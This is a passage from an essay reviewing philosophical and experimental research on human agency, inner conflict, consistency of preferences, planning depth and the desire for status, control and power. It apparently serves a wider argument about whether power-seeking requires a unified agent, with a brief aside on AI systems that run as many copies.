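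In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman begins his explanation of long plans with people's limited time and attention, which prevent them from reconsidering their whole lives every morning. An intention is more than a strong desire, because it settles a question. Once the student intends to become a surgeon, she stops asking whether to do it and works out how. She rules out jobs that would clash with her training, and other people can rely on her when making their own plans. Her plan can start out very incomplete, since she can choose a hospital years later. She also needn't have ranked surgery above every alternative. If research seemed equally good, she could pick either one and still have good reason to stick with it.

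This gives people some of the stability that their desires lack. Bratman allows people to reconsider, since the student might discover that she faints at the sight of blood. But someone who reopens the question whenever she feels tired isn't really planning. In one of his examples, a pianist is offered good wine at dinner every night before he performs. He knows that it spoils his playing, but each night he briefly prefers the wine. Bratman thinks it matters that the pianist would regret giving in and would be glad to have kept to his plan.

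Ainslie's student has to recalculate every Friday and get the right answer. Bratman's planner can often avoid the calculation, and Holton likewise thinks that resisting temptation largely means not reopening the question. These methods could help a divided person get a long way towards power. A politician may love his family, hate fundraising and have no settled view on most issues, but if he has stopped asking whether to run for office, his conflicts will mostly affect how he campaigns.

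### Making oneself one agent

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks these accounts start from a mistaken premise if they treat a person as a set of forces that only need managing. In a 1989 article on personal identity and in her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a person can act only by making herself into one agent.

Korsgaard's argument starts from the fact that a person has only one body. The student can't be in the library and at the party at the same time, so if she wants both, she has to settle the conflict. If she just waited to see which desire won, Korsgaard argues, the result would be something that happened inside her and not something she did. To choose, she must regard herself as more than her desires and use a principle to decide which of them to act on. The choice must also bind her for a while, because most actions take time. She can't study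 for a test if she is prepared to stop whenever another impulse becomes stronger.

Korsgaard borrows the comparison of a soul to a city from Plato's *Republic*. A city with quarrelling citizens can still go to war as a city if it has a constitution that settles whose decision counts. If some of its citizens cross the border and start fighting on their own, the city hasn't declared war. Similarly, a person can keep her conflicting desires, but to act as one person she needs a way of deciding that counts as her own. She creates this unity by acting, and can do so more or less well, whereas the economist's agent is already unified before it acts.

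Ainslie sees no need for someone overseeing the bargaining, because he thinks the bargaining itself is what people call the will. On his view, a person is about as unified as her rules are reliable. Korsgaard would reply that a truce between impulses isn't yet anyone's decision. It is hard to see what experiment could settle the disagreement, since both would expect that a student who follows her principle will be in the library on Friday.

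If Korsgaard is right, nobody has ever gained power through deliberate action without some unity. Napoleon had to be one agent while he planned and fought a campaign, even if he had wanted something different ten years earlier. That weakens the claim that power-seeking needs no unity. But she requires much less unity than the unified planner has. Her argument doesn't show that anyone has a complete ranking of outcomes, goals that last a lifetime, or the habit of looking for the best means.

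Another objection is that a creature might not care whether it meets her standard. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), the philosopher David Enoch imagines someone who is told that he isn't an agent unless he follows certain principles. He answers that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but lacks whatever distinguishes an agent. Enoch was criticising attempts to derive morality from the nature of action, but his point also applies to predictions about behaviour. If competing impulses drove someone to seize a radio station, the staff would be in just as much danger even if, strictly speaking, he hadn't acted.

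The practical part of Korsgaard's argument doesn't depend on that definition. One body can do only one thing at a time, which forces even a very divided person to settle some of her conflicts. This pressure would be weaker for an AI system that runs as many copies, because different copies could pursue opposite aims at the same time.

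## How consistent people are and how far ahead they plan

Models of inner conflict describe how a person can fall short of being a unified planner, but not how far short people usually fall. Experimenters have measured parts of this by checking whether people's choices fit a single ranking, how many steps ahead they think, and how often they revise a plan when the unpleasant part begins. A few researchers have also studied whether more consistent people end up richer, which is one kind of power. Most of the measurements come from small gambles, games and tedious tasks, so they are better evidence about everyday decisions than about a campaign to run a country.

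### Taking what is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that anyone could do the calculations expected utility theory requires. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do them in situations of any complexity.

One of his examples is a man selling his house. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the man must sell by the third day. To get the highest expected price, he has to work backwards. On the third day he will get $16,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse $14,000. If he reaches the second day, he can therefore expect about $16,667, so on the first day he should refuse $16,000 as well and accept only $18,000. His expected price is then about $17,111. Simon's more realistic seller doesn't know the odds and doesn't calculate. He decides that anything above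 $15,000 is satisfactory and takes the first such offer. With these offers he can expect about $16,889, only $222 less.

Simon soon began to call this behaviour satisficing. A satisficer takes an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The wider idea, that people decide with limited time, knowledge and computing capacity, became known as bounded rationality. Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, dates the phrase to 1957.

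A satisficer also doesn't need a single ranking of outcomes. Someone choosing between jobs may have no way to weigh salary against climate or prestige, but she can still look for a job that is acceptable in each respect. Simon suggested that a satisficer's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce.

People who can't find a satisfactory option can lower their standards or widen their search, and Simon thought that the more persistent ones mostly widen it. A councillor who wants a new bridge and can't get one through her committee might settle for repairs to the old bridge. If she is persistent, she might run for mayor instead. She could therefore seek power without looking for the best way to get a bridge.

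Simon based all this on everyday observation and presented it as a proposal. The closest he came to measuring anything was working through two chess positions himself. Looking sixteen moves ahead would have meant considering about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he cut this to fewer than 100 by searching only for clearly winning positions.

### Circular preferences or changing ones

Bounded rationality would be compatible with a consistent ranking if people's shortcuts never led to conflicting choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to test a natural shortcut that would lead to such choices. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference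 in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and choose the safer one. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but also prefer the last to the first.

Eight of 18 Harvard students showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Tversky invited those eight back and offered them each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. People don't always choose the same way between the same two gambles, so he counted a student as preferring whichever gamble the student chose more often. By that standard, six of the eight had circular preferences, and Tversky's statistical test ruled out chance for five of them. One student described the shortcut almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When Tversky asked whether it might make his choices circular, the student answered, "I do not think so, but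 I am not sure."

The pattern appeared more often with some gambles than with others. In a session with 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original set. Only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability between neighbouring gambles, which made the differences harder to ignore.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a person's most frequent choices can form a circle without coming from a circular preference. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her choices look circular in total, although her ranking is consistent on each day.

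There is a way to test for this. If someone has some non-circular ranking at each moment, then for any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

where P is the proportion of occasions on which she makes that choice. The academic just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 70 percent of the time would fail, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. She must hold both of the first two preferences at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever she does, she ought to prefer A to C.

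When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke the rule, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Only one student broke the rule to a statistically significant degree, and did so in both sets with cash prizes. None did in the third set, where the prizes were things like film rentals and sandwiches. To check whether their test could detect circular preferences, they simulated 1,000 patterns of choice that broke the rule, and the test detected about 77 percent.

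*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews Tversky's experiment and four replications. It reports that for about a quarter of participants, another statistical method gives strong evidence against the rule that Regenwetter and colleagues tested. Some of these studies, including Tversky's, had selected people who seemed likely to choose in circles, so the share among people in general is probably lower. It seems likely that only a minority of people have circular preferences, even between gambles designed to produce them.

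Either way, people fall short of the unified planner. Regenwetter and colleagues defend the idea that people rank their options, but they let the ranking change from one choice to the next, and a unified planner's ranking is stable. But these gambles are so similar that few people would have much reason to care which one they got. A politician may be just as inconsistent in choosing between two nearly equal campaign slogans and still be no less determined to win.

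### Choices that people don't add up

People can also be inconsistent because they consider related decisions separately, which economists call narrow bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, adapted an example from Tversky and Kahneman in which people make two choices at once:

- A, a sure gain of £2.40, or B, a 25 percent chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing.
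- C, a sure loss of £7.50, or D, a 75 percent chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing.

Many people play safe with gains and gamble to avoid a loss, so they choose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25 percent chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75 percent chance of losing £7.50. B and C are 10p better whatever happens, so no sensible attitude to risk could justify choosing A and D.

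In a London laboratory, 28 percent of 53 participants chose A and D for real money. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed another 45 people the four combinations with the combined results already worked out, and none chose A and D. In a US survey with hypothetical dollar stakes a hundred times larger, the share fell from 66 percent to 6 percent when people saw the combined results. The researchers estimated that people made about 89 percent of the survey decisions separately, but this estimate depends on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Education made no significant difference to how often people chose badly.

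Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that almost anyone who makes decisions separately, not just people who gamble to avoid losses, will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of choices. The exceptions are people whose caution about a gamble stays the same when a fixed sum is added to every outcome.

When participants saw the combined results, nearly all of them avoided the worse pair, so they evidently preferred more money and had only failed to consider the two decisions together. In one of the other problems, though, 29 percent still chose the worse pair after seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker couldn't explain why. They also didn't try to estimate how often such situations arise outside the laboratory or how much people lose in them. A party leader who made every deal separately would waste some of her influence, but she would still be trying to gain more.

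### Measuring consistency with one number

Economists can measure how far someone's choices are from fitting any single ranking of the options. Suppose a shopper spends 10 on apples and bread on each of two trips. On the first, apples cost 1 and bread costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. On the second, apples cost 2 and bread costs 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves.

But at the first prices, the second basket would have cost only 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. She could have bought it and had 2 left over, so she seems to prefer the first basket. At the second prices, the first basket would also have cost 8, so she seems to prefer the second. If she prefers more to less, no single ranking fits both choices.

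The efficiency index is the largest fraction of her budget at which the contradiction disappears. With 9 to spend instead of 10, she could still have afforded the rejected basket and had money left over, so the contradiction would remain. With 8, she could only just have afforded it, and her choices would be consistent with liking the two baskets equally, so her index is 0.8. Someone whose choices never contradict each other scores 1.

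*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports a large experiment in the Netherlands that used this index. In the experiment, 1,182 adults from a panel representing Dutch-speaking households each made 25 choices online (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013, working paper). Each time, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one, with equal chances for each. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from one choice to the next.

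The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent to remove the contradictions in a typical person's choices. Scores were 2.6 percentage points lower among people with little education, 3.3 points lower among people with low incomes, and 5.1 points lower among older people. In an earlier laboratory study, 93 students and staff at Berkeley made 50 choices each and averaged 0.954. Even someone choosing at random would score well above zero, so these scores aren't percentages of rationality.

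A high score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Someone who put every point in the first account, even when points in the second were cheaper, would score a perfect 1. His choices fit a ranking that cares only about the first account, but since both accounts were equally likely to pay, he could often have expected more money from the second. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter score that counts putting fewer points in the cheaper account as a mistake, and the average fell to 0.733.

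The index measures only one property of a unified planner, having a single ranking of options, and only for one kind of choice during one session. Someone could score 1 in the experiment and still change careers every two years.

### Looking ahead

A plan can fail because the planner stops thinking about it too early. Quentin Huys and colleagues studied this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), using a game in which players moved between six positions. From each position, players could choose between two moves, each of which won or lost a known number of points. They had to plan up to eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences, far more than anyone could check in the time available.

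The researchers inferred from the choices in the game that players tended to stop evaluating a sequence of moves as soon as they reached a large loss. This saves effort, and it does little harm when large losses usually lead to bad results. But players also stopped early in versions of the game where accepting the loss was often the best plan. If one move loses 70 points and the next wins 140, a player who stops at the loss never finds out that the two together win 70. The habit was stronger in people with more symptoms of low mood, although none of them was clinically depressed.

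Someone who thinks this way may miss ways of gaining power that start with a setback. A dissident who won't consider any plan that involves going to prison can't discover that prison might make him famous. He never forms the plan, unlike the present-biased plotter, who plans a coup but keeps putting it off.

Practice seems to help people look further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They couldn't directly observe how far ahead players were thinking, so they built a computer model that explores promising moves, drops weak ones, and sometimes overlooks part of the board, and fitted it to each player's moves. The model also predicted how long people took and where they looked. Stronger players searched more deeply, both in the laboratory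 and among more than a million people who played on their phones.

How far ahead people plan in a board game is a poor guide to how far ahead they plan in life, because the game's rules don't change and players quickly learn whether a plan worked. An expert who plans several moves further ahead than a beginner may never have thought about saving for retirement.

Planning only a short way ahead can still serve a long-term purpose. Simon pointed out that a chess player who can see only ten moves ahead can judge how good his position will be at that point, without working out the rest of the game. He compared this to saving money and keeping it easy to spend. Someone who plans only a year ahead, with only a rough idea of what a strong position looks like, may go on gaining power for decades if he tries to end each year with more money and more allies.

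Most evidence about how far ahead people plan in real life comes from household finances. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asks people which period matters most when they plan their saving and spending, from the next few months to more than ten years, and their answers are spread across the whole range. How people actually handle their money may reveal more than their answers do. Choi and colleagues cite a 2006 study by John Karl Scholz and colleagues, who calculated how much each household would have saved if it had planned optimally over its whole life. The calculation accounted for more than 80 percent of the differences in wealth between households.

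This suggests that many households come close to the behaviour of lifelong planners, but it doesn't show that anyone made a lifelong plan. Pensions and mortgages make people save for decades after they sign up once, and some pensions enrol people automatically. In the Netherlands, for instance, the state pension covers nearly everyone, and most workers also have a pension through their job. Other economists have found large differences in wealth between households with similar lifetime incomes, and some attribute this partly to how much people plan.

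### Present bias in practice

Long plans also fail when people reverse them, as present bias predicts. Experimenters used to look for this bias by asking people to choose between some money now and more later. But someone who receives $20 today needn't spend it today, so her choice may reveal little about when she wants to enjoy things. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared people's choices about money with their choices about when to do unpleasant work.

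In a study lasting several weeks, about eighty Berkeley students divided work between an earlier and a later date. The work was transcribing blurred Greek letters and completing games of Tetris. They chose a division in advance and chose again when the earlier date arrived. The second time, they gave themselves roughly 9 percent less work for that day. The researchers estimated β, a measure of present bias for which 1 means no bias, at about 0.89 for work and about 0.97 for money.

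These estimates imply a much weaker bias than the β of 0.5 that kept the medical student from studying. With a β of 0.89, studying on Friday would be worth −6 + 0.89 × 10 = +2.9 to her, so she would stay at home and study. She would go to the party only if the unpleasantness of studying exceeded 8.9 units, compared with an expected benefit of 10. The average bias would therefore lead a student to abandon only plans whose benefits barely exceed their drawbacks, though some people are much more biased than average.

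When the researchers offered to make the earlier decision binding, 59 percent of the students accepted, and those who were more present-biased were more likely to accept. Hardly anyone would pay more than a trivial amount for it. The students may have thought the problem was small, or may not have foreseen how they would behave. The experiment lasted only weeks, and transcribing Greek letters isn't much like deciding whether to stick with a lifelong ambition.

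### Whether consistency pays

If unity helps people gain power, more consistent people should tend to have more of it. Choi and colleagues tested this for wealth and found that households had 15 to 19 percent more when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher on the efficiency index. The working paper's main estimate, 18 percent, comes from 517 households and adjusts for income, education, occupation and family situation. A relationship this strong would be unlikely to appear by chance (p = 0.017).

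The index is based on only 25 choices about points, yet it helps predict a family's savings. The researchers conclude that it reflects a general ability to make good decisions, and they checked several other explanations. For example, the relationship barely changed when they accounted for what each household had earned two and four years earlier.

But the researchers didn't test whether making people more consistent made them richer. Having money may also free people from worries that would distract them in such a test. A general habit of being careful with numbers could improve both test scores and bank balances, in which case consistency itself might contribute little. Statistical controls can account for such a habit only to the extent that researchers have measured it or something closely related to it.

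Self-control is a different part of unity. The best-known evidence about its effects is *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), in which Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973 until they were 32. Parents, teachers, observers and later the children themselves had rated their self-control between the ages of three and eleven. Children with less self-control grew up to have worse health, more money problems and more criminal convictions. By 32, 43 percent of those in the lowest fifth for self-control had a conviction, compared with 13 percent of those in the highest fifth.

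The differences remained when the researchers took account of intelligence and family background. They also studied British twins and found that the twin with less self-control at five was more likely to be smoking and doing badly at school at twelve. Twins grow up in the same family, so their upbringing is less likely to explain the difference. But they can still differ in other ways, such as birth weight, friends or an illness, so the comparison can't prove that self-control caused the outcomes.

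Both studies bear on whether unity helps gradually or only above a certain level. Moffitt and colleagues found that outcomes improved across the whole range of self-control. Choi and colleagues fitted a straight line, which can't distinguish between the two possibilities. If every household scoring below 0.85 had €100,000 and every household scoring above it had €150,000, the line would still slope upwards.

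If people at every level of self-control would gain from having a little more, that would be a problem for the view that power requires some minimum of unity. But having savings and a clean record is very different from controlling other people. Neither study could provide much evidence about people who seize governments, because an ordinary sample includes too few of them. In some careers, people may also benefit from lacking self-control, if they take risks that a more careful rival would refuse and happen to survive them.

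### Errors that may be worth making

Some psychologists think these measurements make people look less rational than they are. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths propose judging people by how well they use the time and brainpower they have. On their account, a good decision method is the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the resulting decisions − expected cost of the thinking.

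For the man selling his house, this can make a simple rule better than a precise calculation. He could gain $222 on average by working out the best policy. If avoiding the time and trouble of learning the odds and doing the sums is worth more to him than that, he should accept the first offer above $15,000. The same reasoning may explain why players give up on sequences that include a large loss. Even if they sometimes miss the best plan as a result, checking every sequence could take more effort than it is worth.

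A theorist can explain almost any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much time or effort, so Lieder and Griffiths want researchers to specify in advance how much time and effort thinking takes, then test the resulting predictions. They and their colleagues did this for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they think of. If people stop adjusting an estimate when more thought isn't worth the effort, they should adjust less when speed matters more, and adjust more when accuracy matters more. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

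The theory fits some of the other findings less well. Adding up two gambles is easy but would save only 10p in the London experiment, so perhaps it wasn't worth the trouble. If so, people should add them up more often when more money is at stake. In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, however, the share who chose the worse pair rose from 34 to 54 percent when the stakes were a hundred times larger. This test isn't decisive, because the stakes were hypothetical in both groups, so nobody could gain anything by thinking harder.

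Simon had foreseen a more basic difficulty. He agreed that one could calculate how persistent people ought to be if they knew what further search would require and how to weigh their different aims, but he thought that they generally know neither. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that evolution and experience may give people good methods without any calculation. That is plausible for problems people meet often, such as judging prices or distances, but less plausible for attempts to take over a country, which few people have experience with.

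If Lieder and Griffiths are right, people are closer to the unified planner in one respect than their mistakes suggest, because they may search for the best means to their ends about as well as their resources allow, even though they don't find them. A person could therefore have a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes and still make many of the errors in these experiments, and she would make fewer of them with more time or computing power. But Lieder and Griffiths assume that a person has something to maximise and ask how well she maximises it, so their theory doesn't show that people have such a ranking, that their goals last, or that a single part of them controls what they do. More computing power would help the medical student calculate what each Friday night was worth, but it wouldn't make the student's preferences on Thursday and Friday agree.

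## How strongly people seek power, and why

A woman who has inconsistent preferences about gambles and keeps putting off her studying may still spend her whole life wanting to be mayor. The argument from human example relies on people like her, but they are weaker evidence about machines if their ambition is sustained by a love of power that machines may lack.

People use the word "power" for at least four things, and a person can have one without the others. A prison guard has control over other people, which is power over other agents, but he may be poor and disliked. A lottery winner has wealth, which is power over resources. A shepherd who owns his hut and answers to nobody is free from other people's control, which gives him power over his own future options even though he commands no one. A village doctor whom everyone admires has status. Status isn't power in any of these three senses,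 but it often leads to power because people put those they respect in charge.

To distinguish a drive for power from wanting power as a means, researchers can remove whatever the power is good for and see if people still want it. Roughly,

value of having power = value of what it brings + value of having it for its own sake.

Someone who knowingly gives up £2 for power that brings her no other benefit seems to value having that power at £2 or more. But she might have misunderstood the choice or had another motive, so the experimenters have to rule out those explanations.

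### What people say they want

When people rate what matters to them, power comes last. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used surveys from 63 nations in which people rated dozens of values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The study grouped the values into ten types. In samples chosen to represent 13 nations or parts of them, benevolence (caring about the people one knows) averaged 4.72, while power came last at 2.35. Power also came last among about 14,000 schoolteachers and about 19,000 students. American students rated it higher than students elsewhere, at 2.67, but still put it last.

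The ratings don't separate the four things people call power. The score for power averages ratings of social power, authority, wealth and preserving one's public image. Being influential counts towards achievement, which ranked higher than power. Freedom and independence count towards self-direction, which ranked second or tied for second in all three sets of samples. People who say power matters little to them therefore also tend to say running their own lives matters a great deal.

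In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed a large body of research and concluded that it is. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others, and distinguish it from power, which lets a person influence others by controlling resources or punishing them. They say that a fundamental motive must affect people's long-term wellbeing, produce many kinds of behaviour, appear across cultures, ages and personalities, and not be a by-product of another motive.

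Some of their evidence comes from a survey of 1,500 office workers, in which seven out of ten said they would forgo a raise for a more impressive job title. Filing clerks, for instance, preferred the title "data storage specialist" to higher pay. In one laboratory study, 88 percent of participants wanted to rank first or second in their group. In another study, which asked about people's real groups, such as workplaces and sports teams, 55 percent wanted to be at or near the top. Later experiments suggested that people who chose a lower rank did so because they thought the group expected it.

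The desire for status can make people poorer. Chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by giving away their possessions. In an experiment with 226 participants, people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone's status was equal.

Schwartz and Bardi on power and Anderson and colleagues on status can both be right. A nurse may want her colleagues' admiration without wanting to give them orders. The researchers also measured different things, and people can care about respect in practice without adopting it as a principle to live by.

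Self-reports may also understate how much people want power. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that power ranks low because pursuing it often harms others, so societies discourage it. If so, the ratings may reflect what people have learned to approve of more than what tempts them. But they also point out that people's ratings of values predict behaviour such as how they vote and what jobs they choose. In Finland and Israel, people who tended to present themselves favourably didn't rate values as more important than other people did. This is good evidence that most people aren't lying about their values, but they could still be wrong about their motives. The psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues argued in 1989 that people's accounts of their motives agree poorly with the motives researchers infer from stories those people write. For example, someone might sincerely rate authority as unimportant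 but write many stories about winning arguments and taking charge.

An average can also hide a small number of very ambitious people. If 5 percent of people rated power at 7 and everyone else rated it at 2.1, the average would still be about 2.35.

The evidence on status leaves open whether people want it for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues focus on ruling out the idea that people seek status only because they want to belong. They also note that respected people get better access to scarce resources and more say in joint decisions. A person could want status for those benefits even if she didn't care about belonging, and she could gain some power this way without having a drive for power.

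### Giving up money to keep control

Economists often prefer to see what people will pay for rather than ask what they want. In "The Lure of Authority" (2013), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening used a game in which one player, the principal, starts with the right to choose a project that affects both players' earnings. The principal can hand this right to the other player, the agent. Either player can make a costly effort to find out which projects pay well. An agent who will choose the project has more reason to make that effort, so the principal can sometimes earn more by giving up control.

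Principals often kept control even when giving it up would have earned them more. Players in control also put in more effort than was profitable, and many subordinates put in too little. This suggests that people value authority for more than the money it brings. But a principal could also have kept control because she didn't trust the agent to work hard, or because she disliked the risk.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a way to deal with these alternatives. They asked each principal for the minimum effort the agent would have to commit to before she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Each option amounts to a gamble with known chances and prizes, so the researchers later showed her the same gambles without any decision right attached and measured how much each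 was worth to her.

Suppose a principal has a 50 percent chance of winning £20 if she keeps control, and will hand it over only if doing so raises her chance to 60 percent. The two gambles are worth £10 and £12 on average. If she cared only about the money, she would find them equally attractive when offered them again with control no longer at stake. If she now prefers the better gamble, she must have been accepting a worse one to stay in control. Distrust of the agent can't explain this, because the odds already include the agent's effort. A general dislike of risk can't explain it either, because it would affect how she valued the gambles both times.

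A large majority of participants valued control beyond what it earned them. This is some of the best evidence that people want control for its own sake, but it doesn't show that they want to control other people. The principal's decision affects her own earnings as well as the agent's, so she might just dislike having him decide for her rather than enjoy deciding for him.

Ferreira and colleagues, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to try to separate three motives for wanting control: a desire for independence from others, a desire for power, and a desire for self-reliance, or wanting results to depend on oneself. These motives predict different choices. Someone who wants power over people should value control more when it affects another person, while someone who wants self-reliance should value it even when nobody else is affected.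 People in both countries gave up something to keep control, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. This motive can be harmless, and an amateur baker may have a similar one when he makes his own bread instead of buying a better loaf.

Another experiment looked at teams instead of individuals. Teams that reached decisions smoothly valued the right to decide much less than individuals did, often not measurably at all, while teams whose members disagreed valued it very highly. Internal conflict therefore doesn't always weaken a group's desire for control and may even strengthen it. But teammates are separate people, so it would be risky to conclude that someone torn between two careers will value the right to decide more than someone who isn't.

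### Paying for power over other people

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that once people are reasonably comfortable, they pursue power rather than wealth. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) tested a small version of this idea in *Preferences for Power*. In their Power Game, a player can accept a lower payoff in exchange for deciding what someone else gets.

A simplified experiment shows why it is harder than it sounds to test whether people value power for its own sake. Ann can take £10, in which case Bob automatically gets £5, or she can take £9 and choose how much Bob gets, from nothing to £10. If she gives up the pound and gives Bob £10, she may just be generous. If she gives him nothing, she may be spiteful. With either motive, she would want power only as a means of changing how much Bob gets. But if she gives up the pound and still gives Bob £5, she has paid only for the ability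 to decide.

Pikulina and Tergiman found that a substantial fraction of people would accept lower payoffs to have power over others. They concluded that this couldn't be explained by mistakes, confusion, a wish to send a signal or concern about other people's payoffs. People valued power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly. How much they valued it also depended on how much choice they had over that outcome and on their relationship with that person.

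These results suggest that at least some people have a drive for power over others. They don't necessarily conflict with Ferreira's results. A minority may enjoy having power over others while most people want only self-reliance, and a test of the average person could easily miss that minority. The fraction who pay for power over others isn't directly comparable with the large majority who pay to keep control, because the tasks were different.

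Economists have since found the same kind of preference in the general population of six countries, with large differences between individuals. People who paid for power tended to view authoritarianism more favourably, care less about equality, and score higher on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone approves of some groups ranking above others. These links suggest that the choices reflect people's wider attitudes, not just a quirk of the game, but they don't show that people who pay for power in an experiment try to rule anyone outside it.

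Having power over someone else may also appeal to people for several reasons at once. *Allure of Power* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate three of them. Ann might like affecting what Bob gets (distribution), having a free choice about it (discretion), or being recognised as the person who decides (recognition). If she wants recognition, her motive is closer to a desire for status. The experiment also measures how often people buy power and then don't use it, as Ann does when she leaves Bob with £5.

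### Power as freedom from others

Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) asked whether people want power to influence others or to be free from others' influence. A promotion usually brings some of both, since a new manager gives more orders and takes fewer. In nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, thinking of power as autonomy made people want it, but thinking of it as influence over others did not.

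Lammers and colleagues also looked at what satisfies the desire for power. Gaining autonomy reduced it, but gaining influence didn't. They concluded that people want power to control their own lives rather than to control other people. If people do seek power mostly for the sake of freedom, those who have enough freedom should stop seeking more power.

The result about satisfaction has another possible explanation, though. Someone who gains influence and still wants power might not have wanted influence in the first place, but she might also want influence and never be satisfied with the amount she has. A miser who wants more money after winning some hasn't shown that he is indifferent to money. The finding that people don't desire power more when they experience it as influence makes it less likely that most people are insatiable in this way, but a few still might be.

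Power is also an unreliable way to become free. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined data from several studies and found that people who lacked autonomy also tended to lack influence over others, but not the reverse. High influence also didn't go with high autonomy. A retired gardener may do as he likes all day without influencing anyone, and a prime minister who can command an army may be unable to take a day off. Some people may therefore seek office as a means to freedom, mistakenly expecting it to be an effective one.

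Lammers and Ferreira agree that most people aren't mainly trying to dominate others, but they disagree about what people want instead. Lammers emphasises freedom from other people, whereas Ferreira and his colleagues found no significant desire for independence once they had separated it from self-reliance. Lammers studied people's desire for positions of power in general, while Ferreira studied who makes one particular decision. People who don't mind a colleague making a single decision may still hate having a boss, which could explain the different findings.

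### Keeping options open without a distant goal

A person can also gain control over her own future options without planning what to do with them. Researchers who study exploration measure this kind of control as "empowerment", using the formula

empowerment in situation s = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the action someone takes, S′ is the situation that results, and I measures in bits how closely the result depends on the action. The maximum is taken over all the ways she could choose between her actions. If she has four possible actions that reliably lead to four different results, her empowerment is 2 bits. If she is on slippery ice and ends up in a random place whatever she does, it is 0. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses ice as an example of low empowerment, and explains how empowerment differs from curiosity. An artificial agent that seeks only novelty can get stuck watching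 random static on a television, because the picture is always new. An agent that seeks empowerment would lose interest, since nothing it does changes the static.

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine them in pairs to make new objects, which they can also combine. The four starting elements allow only ten pairs, counting an element paired with itself, but the game has up to 720 objects, which would allow 259,560 pairs. Players can't try them all, so their choices are informative.

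Players seemed to prefer combinations that would give them more possibilities later. For example, a player might try to make a human early on because she expects a human to combine with tools, animals and plants, but expects ash to combine with very little. This preference depends on what players know about the real world, and it disappeared in a version of the game that removed the familiar meanings of the objects.

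Players don't need a long plan to do this. At each step, a player can pick whatever seems likely to open the most possibilities, without knowing what she will be making an hour later. Even if her interest shifts from animals to machines, the objects she has already made may still be useful. In another open-ended game, the variety of situations people encountered rose quickly and then levelled off, while their empowerment kept rising steadily.

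It is less clear whether this reveals a drive. A player who wants to discover as many objects as possible has good reason to make the ones that combine with many others, so empowerment would be a means to that goal. Players can also gain options without taking anything from anyone. Outside the game, a person who keeps her options open may just be learning languages and saving money. She starts to gain power over others only when other people control the options she wants.

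### Fear of losing what one has

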